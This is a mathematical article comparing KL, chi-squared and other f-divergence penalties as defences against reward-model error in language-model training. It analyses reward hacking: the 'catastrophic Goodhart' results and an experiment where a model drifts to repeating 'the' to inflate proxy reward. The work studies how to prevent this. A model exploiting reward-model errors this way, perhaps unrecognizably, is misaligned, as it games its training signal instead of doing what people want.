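# Chi-squared and other f-divergence penalties as alternatives to KL regularization in reward optimization

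## Imperfect rewards and the KL penalty

Reward optimization means training a model to produce outputs that score highly on a numerical reward. For language models, the reward usually comes from a second model that developers fit to human judgments, so it only approximates what people want. Training hard on this reward exploits its errors as well as what it gets right. The standard protection is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. KL belongs to a large family called the f-divergences. Another member, the chi-squared divergence, gives a much larger penalty for making a rare output common. Whether the larger penalty is worthwhile depends on the kind of errors in the reward.

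In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) first fine-tuned a language model to summarize Reddit posts. Labelers compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and the team trained a reward model to predict the labelers' choices. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the summarizer to score higher on the reward model. They subtracted a penalty from each summary's score, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the summary's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the original fine-tuned model.

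The original summarizer is the *base policy* (in reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that picks the outputs). The reward model's score is the *proxy reward* U, the summary's actual quality on the same scale is the *true reward* V, and the difference X = U − V is the *reward error*. A test with edited summaries revealed part of this error. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, people picked the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Long summaries therefore tend to have a positive X, and a policy can raise U by writing at length.

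The team also trained a series of policies with different values of β against an early version of the reward model. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preference. *Overoptimization* is a fall in true reward while the proxy keeps rising. The goal is a *true gain*, a rise in average V over the base policy.

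### Measuring the distance from the base policy

Fix one prompt, and let π₀(y) and π(y) be the probabilities of output y under the base policy and the new policy. Their quotient w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) is the *density ratio*. Averaged over outputs of the base policy it always equals 1. An *f-divergence* takes a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages it in the same way:

D(π, π₀) = E₀[f(w)],

where E₀ stands for the average under the base policy. The result is zero when the two policies agree and never negative. The choice f(w) = w log w gives the KL divergence, which equals the new policy's average of log w (in units of nats, if the logarithm is natural). The choice f(w) = (w − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, which equals the new policy's average of w, minus 1.

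The KL and chi-squared divergences can differ greatly for the same change in policy. Suppose the base policy produces some output once in a million samples, and a new policy produces it once in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. The density ratio at that output is 1,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is about 1.

A divergence can restrain optimization in two ways. A *penalty* fixes β and maximizes the average of U minus β times the divergence, so the policy moves only as far as the gain in reward justifies. (For chi-squared, the penalty is β/2 times the divergence, which simplifies the algebra.) A small β means strong optimization. A *budget* limits the divergence and maximizes the average of U among policies within that limit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the budget form in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment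 under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fixed β for summaries, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For continuing a story in a given style, they adjusted β during training, by at most 2% per step, until the KL divergence settled at a target of 6 or 10 nats. They adjusted it because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. A third option is to stop training once the divergence reaches a threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that an explicit KL penalty yields more proxy reward than early stopping at the same KL distance, but no more true reward.

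When the reward is well behaved, penalizing a divergence and capping it at a fixed budget lead to the same set of policies, because each budget corresponds to some β. The same β lets a policy move different distances under KL and chi-squared, so a ranking of the two at equal β may not hold at equal divergence. When the reward is badly behaved, the correspondence between budget and β fails even within a single divergence.

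### The best policy under a KL penalty

Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this happens even when the reward is perfect, because the objective doesn't reward variety.

The KL penalty changes the answer. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another cannot help, so the marginal value U(y) − β(log w(y) + 1) must be the same for every output. It follows that log w(y) equals U(y)/β plus a constant, or

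w(y) = exp(U(y)/β) / Z, with Z = E₀[exp(U/β)].

The new policy reweights the base policy exponentially in reward, an operation known as *exponential tilting*. To see that this is the best policy overall, write π_opt for the tilted policy and rearrange the objective, for any π whatever:

E_π[U] − β KL(π, π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π, π_opt).

The last term is zero when π = π_opt and lowers the total otherwise. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and exp(U/β) as the evidence. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula's form to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory of the 2000s, and says the language-model literature largely rediscovered it.

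Exponential tilting can change an output's odds drastically, because each extra unit of reward multiplies them by exp(1/β). Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to a standard deviation of 1, so at β = 0.03 the exact optimum multiplies the odds of an output over one that scores a standard deviation lower by about 3 × 10¹⁴. Training may not reach that optimum. In a test on positive sentiment, where they could estimate the best attainable reward, their policies were still well short of it after two million sampled continuations, though longer runs closed most of the gap.

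The formula also needs Z to be finite, a condition that *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes in its version of the theorem. If Z is infinite, the maximum value β log Z is also infinite, and for any policy there is another that scores higher on the penalized objective. This cannot happen to a language model with a length limit, because its set of possible outputs is finite, as in the proofs of *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), which makes Z finite. But even a finite Z can come almost entirely from a few extreme outputs, and the tilted policy then puts almost all its probability on those. The infinite case is an idealized version of this.

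### Light and heavy tails

Whether Z is finite depends on how quickly the probability of a large reward falls as the reward grows. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if that probability falls more slowly than every exponential decay, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Most of what follows uses four standard cases.

In an exponential tail, each additional unit of reward divides the remaining probability by the same factor. A Gaussian tail falls faster than any exponential. A lognormal variable has a Gaussian logarithm, so it typically varies by multiples. A Pareto tail falls as a power, P(X > x) ≈ x^(−α), where α is the *tail index*. With α = 3, every doubling of x divides the probability by eight. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The mean is finite only for α above 1, and the variance only for α above 2.

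| Error distribution | P(X > 10) | P(X > 1,000) | Average of exp(X/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1) | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ | finite for every β |
| Exponential (rate 1) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ | finite only for β above 1 |
| Lognormal (logarithm with mean 0, variance 1) | 0.01 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² | infinite for every β |
| Pareto (α = 3, starting at 1) | 0.001 | 10⁻⁹ | infinite for every β |

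Exponential tails count as light, but with them the KL optimum exists only while β stays above a threshold. Zhang and colleagues instead use a scale of tails that fall like exp(−x^θ), where θ = 2 behaves like a Gaussian, θ = 1 is exponential, and anything below 1 is heavy. Lognormal and Pareto tails are heavier than any on this scale.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed how much rides on this distinction. Their result for light tails is encouraging. If X and V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the average true reward of the KL-penalized optimum grows without limit as β falls to zero. The error does no lasting harm, because pushing up the sum V + X keeps pushing up V as well. (For the limit to make sense the optimum has to exist at every β, which excludes exponential tails.)

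Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. In their example of what can go wrong without it, V is a standard Gaussian, and the error is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4 where V lies between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. The proxy is unbiased at every level of true reward and has light tails, but very high scores come almost entirely from outputs in that middle range. As β falls, the average true reward approaches 1. Kwa and colleagues select outputs above a rising threshold of U instead of tilting, and they put the limit at 0. That looks like a slip, because the better of the noisy outputs still clear a high threshold far more often than the worse ones, so the limit is 1 in that case too. Either limit supports their point that true reward does not grow without bound.

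Suppose the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed under the base policy, while the true reward V is light-tailed. Then for any target reward and any positive bound on KL divergence, there is a policy whose average proxy reward exceeds the target and whose divergence stays below the bound. A small KL divergence can only slightly change the average of a light-tailed quantity, so as the divergence shrinks, the average true reward of these policies approaches that of the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call unlimited proxy reward with no true gain *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

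A policy can raise the average by a fixed amount by choosing an output of value t only about 1/t of the time. This adds roughly (log w)/t to the KL divergence, where w is the ratio of the output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. Under a heavy tail, log w grows more slowly than t, so the added divergence vanishes as t grows.

For the Pareto error in the table, the base policy produces an error above one million with probability 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that produces such an error once in 100,000 samples, and otherwise copies the base policy, raises the average proxy reward by about 15, with a KL divergence from the base policy of 0.0003 nats.

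Kwa and colleagues wrote in an earlier post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), that such a policy would be hard to recognize from its outputs. They had first written "impossible", but softened the word after a commenter objected that training would have to encounter the extreme outputs to learn them, and that such large rewards should stand out as outliers.

The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it does not show that training will find them. Under a fixed KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues expect that proxy reward and divergence would more likely both grow without bound, and that true reward might rise along the way. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget, because it limits true reward but not proxy reward. They imagine a policy with three adjustable properties: the quality of its ordinary outputs, how often it exploits the error, and how severely it does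 so. Once the exploits are severe enough, making them less frequent loses much more proxy reward than lowering ordinary quality does, so quality falls. They present this argument as informal. If V is also heavy-tailed, even the theorem's conclusion about true reward no longer holds, because a small KL divergence no longer ensures that the average of V changes little.

The weak point of the KL penalty is its logarithm. When a policy moves probability onto an extreme output, the KL penalty per unit of probability moved is proportional to log w, while the chi-squared penalty is proportional to w. In the Pareto example, log w is about 30 and w is 10¹³.

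## How each divergence shapes the optimal policy

Under any f-divergence penalty, including KL, the best policy is the one where no small shift of probability can raise the objective. The slope of f determines how much probability a high-scoring output gains and whether a low-scoring output keeps any.

### From penalty to policy

Write the penalized objective as an average under the base policy, E₀[wU − βf(w)]. The density ratio w must average to 1 and cannot be negative. A Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of the average. It acts as a price on probability, and it splits the problem into a separate one for each output: choose w ≥ 0 to maximize

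w(U − λ) − βf(w).

The derivative is zero where βf′(w) = U − λ, so

w = (f′)⁻¹((U − λ)/β).

Because f is convex, its slope rises with w, so the point where the slope equals (U − λ)/β is a maximum, and a higher reward never gives a lower density ratio. If the slope at w = 0 is already above (U − λ)/β, any increase in w adds more penalty than reward after subtracting λ, so the best choice is w = 0. Raising λ lowers the average of w, so only one value of λ brings that average to 1.

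*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives the full result, including the zero case. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) derive it using an additional multiplier for each output to enforce w ≥ 0. They first give a version that divides by a normalizing constant instead of subtracting λ. The two versions agree for KL, because subtracting a constant in an exponent divides the exponential by a constant, but only the version with λ is correct in general for other divergences.

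Limiting the divergence to a fixed budget gives the same formula. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) proves this for a finite set of outputs and a budget too small to allow always picking the best one. In that case, β is the same for all prompts and is set so that the policy uses exactly the whole budget, while λ varies by prompt.

The formulas are easier to compare when f has zero slope at w = 1, so each form below includes the multiple of w − 1 needed to achieve this. Adding that term leaves the divergence unchanged because w − 1 averages to zero. With this choice, λ is the reward at which an output keeps its base probability. Outputs with higher rewards gain probability, and those with lower rewards lose it.

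### KL and chi-squared side by side

For KL, f(w) = w log w − w + 1 has slope log w, so the optimum is w = exp((U − λ)/β). This is exponential tilting with λ = β log Z.

For the chi-squared penalty, f(w) = (w − 1)²/2 and the slope is w − 1. The optimum is w = max(0, 1 + (U − λ)/β), or, writing c for λ − β,

w = max(0, U − c)/β, with c chosen so that E₀[max(0, U − c)] = β.

Outputs that score below the cutoff c get no probability at all. Above it, the density ratio rises in a straight line. An extra unit of reward adds 1/β to the density ratio, whereas under KL it multiplies the ratio by exp(1/β). At β = 0.03, that means adding 33 instead of multiplying by 3 × 10¹⁴. (Wang and colleagues write the penalty as β(w − 1)², so their β is half of the β used here.)

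If all rewards lie between 0 and R, the chi-squared density ratio cannot exceed 1 + R/β, while the KL ratio can approach exp(R/β). With R = 10β, those limits are 11 and about 22,000. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proves limits of the same order for KL and for a penalty that adds KL to chi-squared.

To illustrate both formulas, suppose the base policy has four possible outputs with proxy rewards 0, 1, 2 and 10, and produces the last output 1% of the time. The first three proxy rewards are correct, but the last output's true reward is 0.

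| | Base policy | KL, β = 1 | Chi-squared, β = 1 | KL, β = 3.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of reward 0 | 25% | 0.1% | 0% | 15.7% |
| Probability of reward 1 | 50% | 0.6% | 44.7% | 42.7% |
| Probability of reward 2 | 24% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| Probability of reward 10 | 1% | 98.5% | 9.9% | 13.6% |
| Average proxy reward | 1.1 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Average true reward | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.36 | 0.99 |

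At β = 1, the KL policy puts almost all its probability on the faulty output, but it has moved much further from the base policy than the chi-squared policy has. The last column therefore uses a larger KL coefficient, chosen so that both policies get the same proxy reward. The KL policy still gets most of its extra proxy reward from the faulty output and gains almost no true reward. The chi-squared policy relies less on that output and gains more by dropping the worst output and favoring the one worth 2.

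The example favors chi-squared because the highest reward is wrong. If the reward of 10 had been real, the policy in the second column would have been by far the best of the four. The policy can also still collapse onto a single output under a chi-squared penalty. With β at 0.08 or below, the cutoff c reaches 2, and the chi-squared optimum in this example produces only the faulty output.

### The power family

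KL and chi-squared both belong to a family with one parameter p:

f_p(w) = (w^p − 1 − p(w − 1)) / (p(p − 1)).

Its slope is (w^(p−1) − 1)/(p − 1), so for p above 1 the optimum is

w = max(0, 1 + (p − 1)(U − λ)/β)^(1/(p−1)).

Setting p = 2 gives the chi-squared formula. As p falls to 1, the formula approaches exp((U − λ)/β), just as (1 + x/n)^n approaches exp(x) as n grows, and the penalty becomes KL. For large rewards, the density ratio grows like U^(1/(p−1)), which is U² at p = 1.5, U at p = 2 and √U at p = 3. For an output whose reward is 10β above λ, the density ratio is about 22,000 under KL, 36 at p = 1.5, 11 under chi-squared and 4.6 at p = 3.

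A very large p effectively caps w. The term w^p hardly matters while w is below 1 but explodes above it, so with β fixed, the cap is 1 and the policy stays at the base policy. Shrinking β in proportion to M^(−p) as p grows raises the cap to M. The penalty then has no effect until an output is M times as likely as under the base policy, and it prevents any increase beyond that.

The family also extends below p = 1. At p = 1/2 it gives twice the squared Hellinger divergence, which compares square roots of probabilities. At p = 0 it gives the forward KL divergence, which is KL with the two policies swapped, and at p = −1 it gives a Neyman chi-squared divergence, which also swaps the policies. The α-divergences of Wang and colleagues, with α between 0 and 1, correspond to p = 1 − α. For every p below 1, the slope of f levels off at 1/(1 − p) instead of growing without limit, which has severe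 consequences when rewards are unbounded.

### Penalties that grow only linearly

If the slope of f has an upper limit, the penalty grows at most in proportion to w. Moving a given amount of probability onto a rare output then adds about the same penalty whether the base policy produces that output once in a thousand samples or once in a trillion. Under KL and chi-squared, the penalty is larger for rarer outputs.

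A forward KL penalty can leave the objective with no optimal policy. Suppose the proxy reward has a Gaussian distribution under the base policy, and a new policy follows the base policy 99% of the time and otherwise samples from the base policy's outputs with reward above t. The new policy's average proxy reward is at least 0.01t plus a constant. Its density ratio w relative to the base policy is at least 0.99 for every output, so the forward KL divergence, which is the base policy's average of −log w, is at most −log 0.99, or about 0.01, for any t. Raising t therefore raises the objective without limit, whatever the penalty coefficient β.

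KL avoids this problem for Gaussian rewards. A Gaussian reward exceeds t with probability roughly exp(−t²/2), so log w, the KL penalty per unit of probability moved, grows like t²/2 and eventually overtakes the reward t. A penalty with a bounded slope fails whenever the reward is unbounded above, however light its tail.

The catastrophic Goodhart result of Kwa and colleagues also carries over. Suppose the error X is Gaussian and independent of the true reward V, and the new policy draws a fraction 1/√t of its outputs from those with X above t and the rest from the base policy. As t grows, proxy reward rises without limit and the divergence shrinks to zero, while true reward stays at its base level. Under KL, such policies exist only when the error is heavy-tailed.

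The best attainable value of the objective shows how much each penalty requires of the reward. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, write it as

β · min over a of E₀[f\*(U/β − a) + a],

where f\*(s) is the largest value of sw − f(w) over all w ≥ 0. For KL, f\*(s) = exp(s) − 1, which gives back the requirement that Z be finite. For chi-squared, f\* grows like s²/2, so it is enough that the base policy's average of U² is finite. When the slope of f has an upper limit, f\* is infinite for every s above that limit, and only a reward with a maximum keeps the value finite.

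The table lists the formulas, where s = (U − λ)/β. The last column gives the density ratio of the output with reward 10 in the best policy at β = 1. It uses a modified version of the earlier example, in which that output appears once in a million samples and the outputs with rewards 0, 1 and 2 appear about 25%, 50% and 25% of the time. The ratio cannot exceed a million.

| Penalty | f(w) | Slope at w = 0 | Slope for large w | Optimal w | Ratio for the rare output |
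|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, p = 3 | (w³ − 3w + 2)/6 | −1/2 | unlimited | √max(0, 1 + 2s) | 4.4 |
| Chi-squared (p = 2) | (w − 1)²/2 | −1 | unlimited | max(0, 1 + s) | 10 |
| KL (p = 1) | w log w − w + 1 | −∞ | unlimited | exp(s) | 6,300 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√w − 1)² | −∞ | 1 | 1/(1 − s)², for s below 1 | 987,000 |
| Forward KL (p = 0) | w − 1 − log w | −∞ | 1 | 1/(1 − s), for s below 1 | 888,000 |
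| Jensen–Shannon | w log w − (w + 1) log((w + 1)/2) | −∞ | log 2 | exp(s)/(2 − exp(s)), for s below log 2 | 999,800 |
| Total variation | half the distance of w from 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 for s below −1/2; 1 for s between −1/2 and 1/2; any value from 1 up at s = 1/2 | 1,000,000 |

Jensen–Shannon compares each policy with the average of the two, and total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one policy into the other. Under these two penalties, as well as squared Hellinger and forward KL, the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on an output that the base policy almost never produces. The probability of that output rises to 0.6% under KL and 0.001% under chi-squared.

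All rows use the same β, but their policies may differ in distance from the base policy. Raising β can fix any one case. Under forward KL, for example, the rare output no longer takes a sizeable share of the probability once β passes about 9. But for any fixed β, a high enough reward on that output gives it a sizeable share again. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) includes this restriction in its table of optima. For squared Hellinger, λ must exceed U − β for every output, which is impossible if U has no maximum.

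Some papers nevertheless treat forward KL and Jensen–Shannon as well-behaved. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes both among the divergences that satisfy its conditions, but it assumes rewards between 0 and 1. A best policy also exists when the set of outputs is finite, because the reward then has a maximum. As the last column shows, that policy can still be undesirable.

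*EMA Policy Gradient* also offers a way to put the different penalties on one scale, by converting each into a KL penalty on an altered reward. A chi-squared penalty on U has the same optimum as a KL penalty on

β log(1 + (U − λ)/β),

as long as the quantity inside the logarithm is positive. Switching from KL to chi-squared is thus equivalent to compressing high rewards logarithmically before optimizing them. Forward KL corresponds to the altered reward −β log(1 − (U − λ)/β), which stretches high rewards and becomes infinite as U approaches λ + β. The conversion is not a shortcut for training, since λ depends on the prompt and on β and has to be known first.

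### Deleted outputs and the reward formula

A penalty's slope at w = 0 determines whether the optimal policy can remove low-reward outputs completely. The slope of the KL penalty falls to −∞ as an output's probability approaches zero, so the policy never removes an output completely. The slope of the chi-squared penalty only falls to −1, so the policy gives zero probability to any output whose reward is more than β below λ. In the power family, this threshold is β/(p − 1) below λ, so a higher p removes outputs with rewards closer to λ, and it also limits more tightly how much the probability of good outputs can increase.

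The chi-squared optimum can give zero probability to a large share of the base policy's outputs. With a Gaussian proxy reward of standard deviation 1, it deletes the lowest-scoring 18% of outputs at β = 1 and 82% at β = 0.1. It keeps every output only if β is at least the gap between the average reward and the lowest one. A language model cannot delete outputs exactly, because its final layer gives every token a positive probability, but training can bring their probabilities close to zero.

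*f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (2018) noted that an output's probability can fall to zero when a policy improves in steps, each starting from the previous policy. Each step multiplies the output's current probability by a density ratio, so a probability of zero stays at zero. If the proxy reward underrates a good output and one step removes it, correcting the reward in the next step doesn't bring it back.

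Deletion also breaks a formula that some training methods depend on. Under KL, solving the optimum for the reward gives U = β log w + λ. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this formula to train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one output to another depends only on the difference between the outputs' rewards. The unknown λ is the same for both outputs and cancels, so DPO can predict the preference from the two density ratios.

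Wang and colleagues extend the method to other divergences through the general formula U = βf′(w) + λ. Their derivation adds an unknown multiplier to this formula for each output. The multiplier can be positive only where the policy's probability is zero, so it drops out if every output has positive probability. They therefore require that f′ be invertible and that 0 ∉ dom(f′), which means that f′ has no finite value at w = 0. KL, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the power family with p between 0 and 1 meet these conditions, but chi-squared and total variation do not.

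For chi-squared, the formula still works on the outputs the policy keeps, where U = βw + c. For a deleted output, we can infer from the policy only that U is at most c. In the four-output example, the optimum at β = 1 would be the same if the worst output had a reward of −100 instead of 0. If we applied the formula to deleted outputs, it would give them all the reward c and predict that people are evenly split between any two of them, even if one is much worse.

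In Proposition 2.3, Wu and colleagues use the same condition to write the optimal policy as (f′)⁻¹((U − λ)/β) without a separate rule for zeros. Kallus assumes an equivalent condition, that f′ falls to −∞ as w approaches 0. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* shows that a chi-squared penalty has a unique optimal policy without the condition. The condition matters for methods that must recover the reward from the policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues add a KL term to the chi-squared term, and the KL term's slope at zero is enough to keep every output's probability positive.

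## Heavy-tailed reward error under a chi-squared penalty

Under a chi-squared penalty, the density ratio grows only linearly with proxy reward. This prevents catastrophic Goodhart at any fixed β if the proxy reward has finite variance under the base policy. If the variance is infinite, the chi-squared penalty fails just as KL does. Even with finite variance, a small enough β pushes the policy towards outputs whose high scores are almost all error, and the gain in true reward falls back towards zero.

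### The finite-variance threshold

Kwa and colleagues get around the KL penalty with a policy that makes errors above a high level t occur about 1/t of the time. To calculate the chi-squared penalty for the same policy, suppose the error X exceeds t with probability t^(−α) under the base policy, and the new policy raises that probability to g/t, for some fixed g. The average error above t is tα/(α − 1), so the proxy gain is about gα/(α − 1), however large t is.

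The density ratio in the tail is

w = (g/t) / t^(−α) = g t^(α−1).

Outside the tail w is close to 1. The chi-squared divergence is therefore about the tail's base probability times w²:

t^(−α) × g² t^(2α−2) = g² t^(α−2).

If α is below 2, this vanishes as t grows, and the policy gets its proxy gain for almost nothing. If α is above 2, it explodes. The KL divergence is about (g/t) log w, which vanishes in both cases. With g = 1 and t = 10,000, the numbers are:

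| | α = 1.5 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability of an error above t | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² |
| Density ratio in the tail | 100 | 10⁸ |
| Proxy gain | 3 | 1.5 |
| KL divergence | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.01 | 10,000 |

Kwa and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail index is 3. They increase the probability of values above t to t^(−0.8). As t grows, the mean increases without bound while the KL divergence shrinks to zero. The chi-squared divergence of these policies grows like t^1.4.

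This only rules out one way of exploiting the tail. To rule out all of them, let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of U under the base policy. Because w − 1 averages to zero, the proxy gain of any policy is E₀[(w − 1)(U − μ)], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

proxy gain ≤ σ √χ²,

where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the base policy. A finite σ thus limits what any policy can gain within a given chi-squared budget. It also limits the penalized objective: the gain minus (β/2)χ² can never exceed σ²/(2β).

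The converse holds too. Suppose the upper tail of U has infinite variance but a finite mean. Clip U to the range from 0 to T, call the result U_T, and let v be its variance under the base policy, which grows without limit as T does. Now set

w = 1 + v^(−3/4) (U_T − E₀[U_T]).

For large T this is never negative, so it defines a policy. Its chi-squared divergence is v^(−3/2) × v = v^(−1/2), which goes to zero. Its proxy gain is at least v^(−3/4) × v = v^(1/4), which goes to infinity. If V has a finite variance, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average changes by at most V's standard deviation times √χ², so average true reward returns to the base level. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore occurs in full under a chi-squared penalty, as it does under a KL penalty.

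The construction also covers α = 2, where the simpler policy has the same divergence g² at every t. Although the variance grows only logarithmically with T, it is still infinite, so the penalty fails. Lognormal errors and errors with tails like exp(−x^θ) have finite variance, so the chi-squared penalty works for both families. Among Pareto tails with a finite mean, it fails only when 1 < α ≤ 2.

The same threshold appears in extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large events. Suppose an insurer fits a distribution to past losses and asks how heavy the tail could be if the true distribution lies within some divergence δ of the fit. Raising an event's probability from a small q to p adds about p²/q to the chi-squared divergence, so p can reach about √(δq). A tail of x^(−α) can thus become as heavy as x^(−α/2). Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds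 based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, note that the tail index corresponds to the number of finite moments. The mean therefore stays finite above the threshold α/2 = 1.

*On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) shows that every KL neighborhood of a reference distribution, however small, contains a distribution whose tail probability is at least a constant divided by the squared logarithm of the reference tail probability. For a Pareto reference, that tail falls only like 1/(log x)², so the mean is infinite. For an exponential reference, it falls like 1/x², so the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. Blanchet and Murthy consider such worst cases too pessimistic to be useful to an insurer, but training a policy on a proxy reward pushes it toward these distributions.

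### Where a reward's tail index might come from

Kwa and colleagues produced a heavy-tailed failure in training by adding an artificial error to a reward model's score, based on how often a response contained the word "the". They trained a billion-parameter language model, adjusting the KL penalty to hold the divergence near 0.5. Midway through training, the responses were reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later they were mostly "the", and the proxy reward passed 10⁹. Kwa and colleagues say that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

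Errors that depend on a count can easily have a Pareto tail. Suppose, for illustration, that each additional "the" in a response halves its probability and multiplies its error by r. The tail index is then log 2 / log r. The error has finite variance, and a chi-squared penalty limits the damage, only if this index exceeds 2, which requires r to be below √2, or about 1.41. The index is 3 at r = 1.26 but 1.5 at r = 1.59, so a modest difference in how the error grows can determine whether the variance is finite.

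Scores from existing reward models appear to have finite variance. Kwa and colleagues used the seven-billion-parameter Starling reward model to score 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. The result was less clear on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. For the higher scores, they estimated 1/α at about 0.20, which would mean a tail index of 5 and a finite variance, but they judged the data also consistent with a light tail. These samples provide little information about outputs that the base policy produces less than once in 30,000 tries, and optimization shifts the policy toward exactly such outputs.

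The variance is finite when outputs have a length limit, but it can still be large enough to make the bound useless. A Pareto error with α = 1.5, capped at one million, has a standard deviation of about 63. A chi-squared divergence of only 0.01 could then allow error alone to raise the proxy reward by about 6.

### A rare error

The choice of penalty also matters when errors are rare and bounded. Let V have a standard normal distribution under the base policy. One output in a million, independently of V, gets an error of 100, and all others are scored correctly.

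Exponential tilting treats V and X separately here, because exp((V + X)/β) is a product. The normal distribution of V shifts up by 1/β, so the true gain is exactly 1/β. The probability of the error becomes

10⁻⁶ exp(100/β) / (1 − 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁶ exp(100/β)).

At β = 9.1 the true gain is only 0.11, yet the policy already produces the error 5.4% of the time. Nearly all of its 0.54 nats of KL divergence from the base policy comes from making the error more likely, and the improvement in V accounts for about 0.006 nats.

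Under a chi-squared penalty with β = 1, the density ratio is U − c where U exceeds a cutoff c. The error is too rare to affect c much, so c is close to −0.90, its value for a standard normal reward. A faulty output gets a density ratio of about 101, which raises its probability from one in a million to one in 10,000. The true gain is 0.82, and the chi-squared divergence is 0.73. The policy's KL divergence is about 0.41 nats, below the general upper bound of log(1 + χ²), which is 0.55 nats here.

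| | KL, β = 9.1 | KL, β = 11.2 | Chi-squared, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gain | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Proxy gain | 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Probability of the error | 5.4% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.41 |

In the middle column, the KL policy matches the chi-squared policy's proxy gain instead of its divergence. It stays very close to the base policy, but almost 90% of its proxy gain is error. In both comparisons, the chi-squared policy achieves several times the KL policy's true gain.

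Comparing the penalties at the same β would give a different answer. At β = 1, the KL policy has a true gain of 1, more than the chi-squared policy's 0.82, but it moves about 14 nats from the base policy and produces the error almost every time. It loses no true reward by doing so only because V and X are independent, so faulty outputs are as good as any others on average. If large errors mark nonsensical outputs, as they did in the "the" experiment, this policy would produce nonsense almost every time.

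The chi-squared penalty can also fail here if β is too small. At β = 0.001, the true gain is 3.0 and about 10% of outputs contain the error. At β = 0.0001, the gain falls to 0.2 and the share rises to 96%. At β = 0.00005, the gain is 0.02 and practically every output contains the error. A Pareto error has no upper limit, but this error never exceeds 100, so a still smaller β eventually makes the policy choose among faulty outputs by their true quality, and the gain recovers.

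### Why the true gain vanishes as β goes to zero

Keep V standard normal and let X be an independent Pareto error with α = 3, starting at 1. The variance of U is 1.75, so the chi-squared optimum exists for every β. Its density ratio is again max(0, U − c)/β, where β = E₀[max(0, U − c)]. V averages zero under the base policy, so the true gain is

E₀[V max(0, U − c)] / β.

For a standard normal V, integration by parts gives E[V h(V)] = E[h′(V)]. Holding X fixed and taking h(V) = max(0, V + X − c), the derivative is 1 when U exceeds c and 0 otherwise. The numerator is therefore just the probability that U exceeds c, and

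true gain = P₀(U > c) / E₀[max(0, U − c)] = 1 / m(c),

where P₀ is probability under the base policy and m(c) is the *mean excess*, the average amount by which rewards above c exceed it.

At a large β, the cutoff is low enough that almost every output exceeds it. The mean excess is about β, and the true gain is about 1/β. As β falls, the cutoff c rises and the mean excess shrinks at first. But once c is high, the mean excess in a Pareto tail is about c/(α − 1), which grows in proportion to c. The true gain is then about (α − 1)/c, which goes to zero as β keeps falling.

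| β | Cutoff c | True gain | Proxy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −8.5 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 | 7.3 | 0.29 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 71 | 0.03 | 210 |

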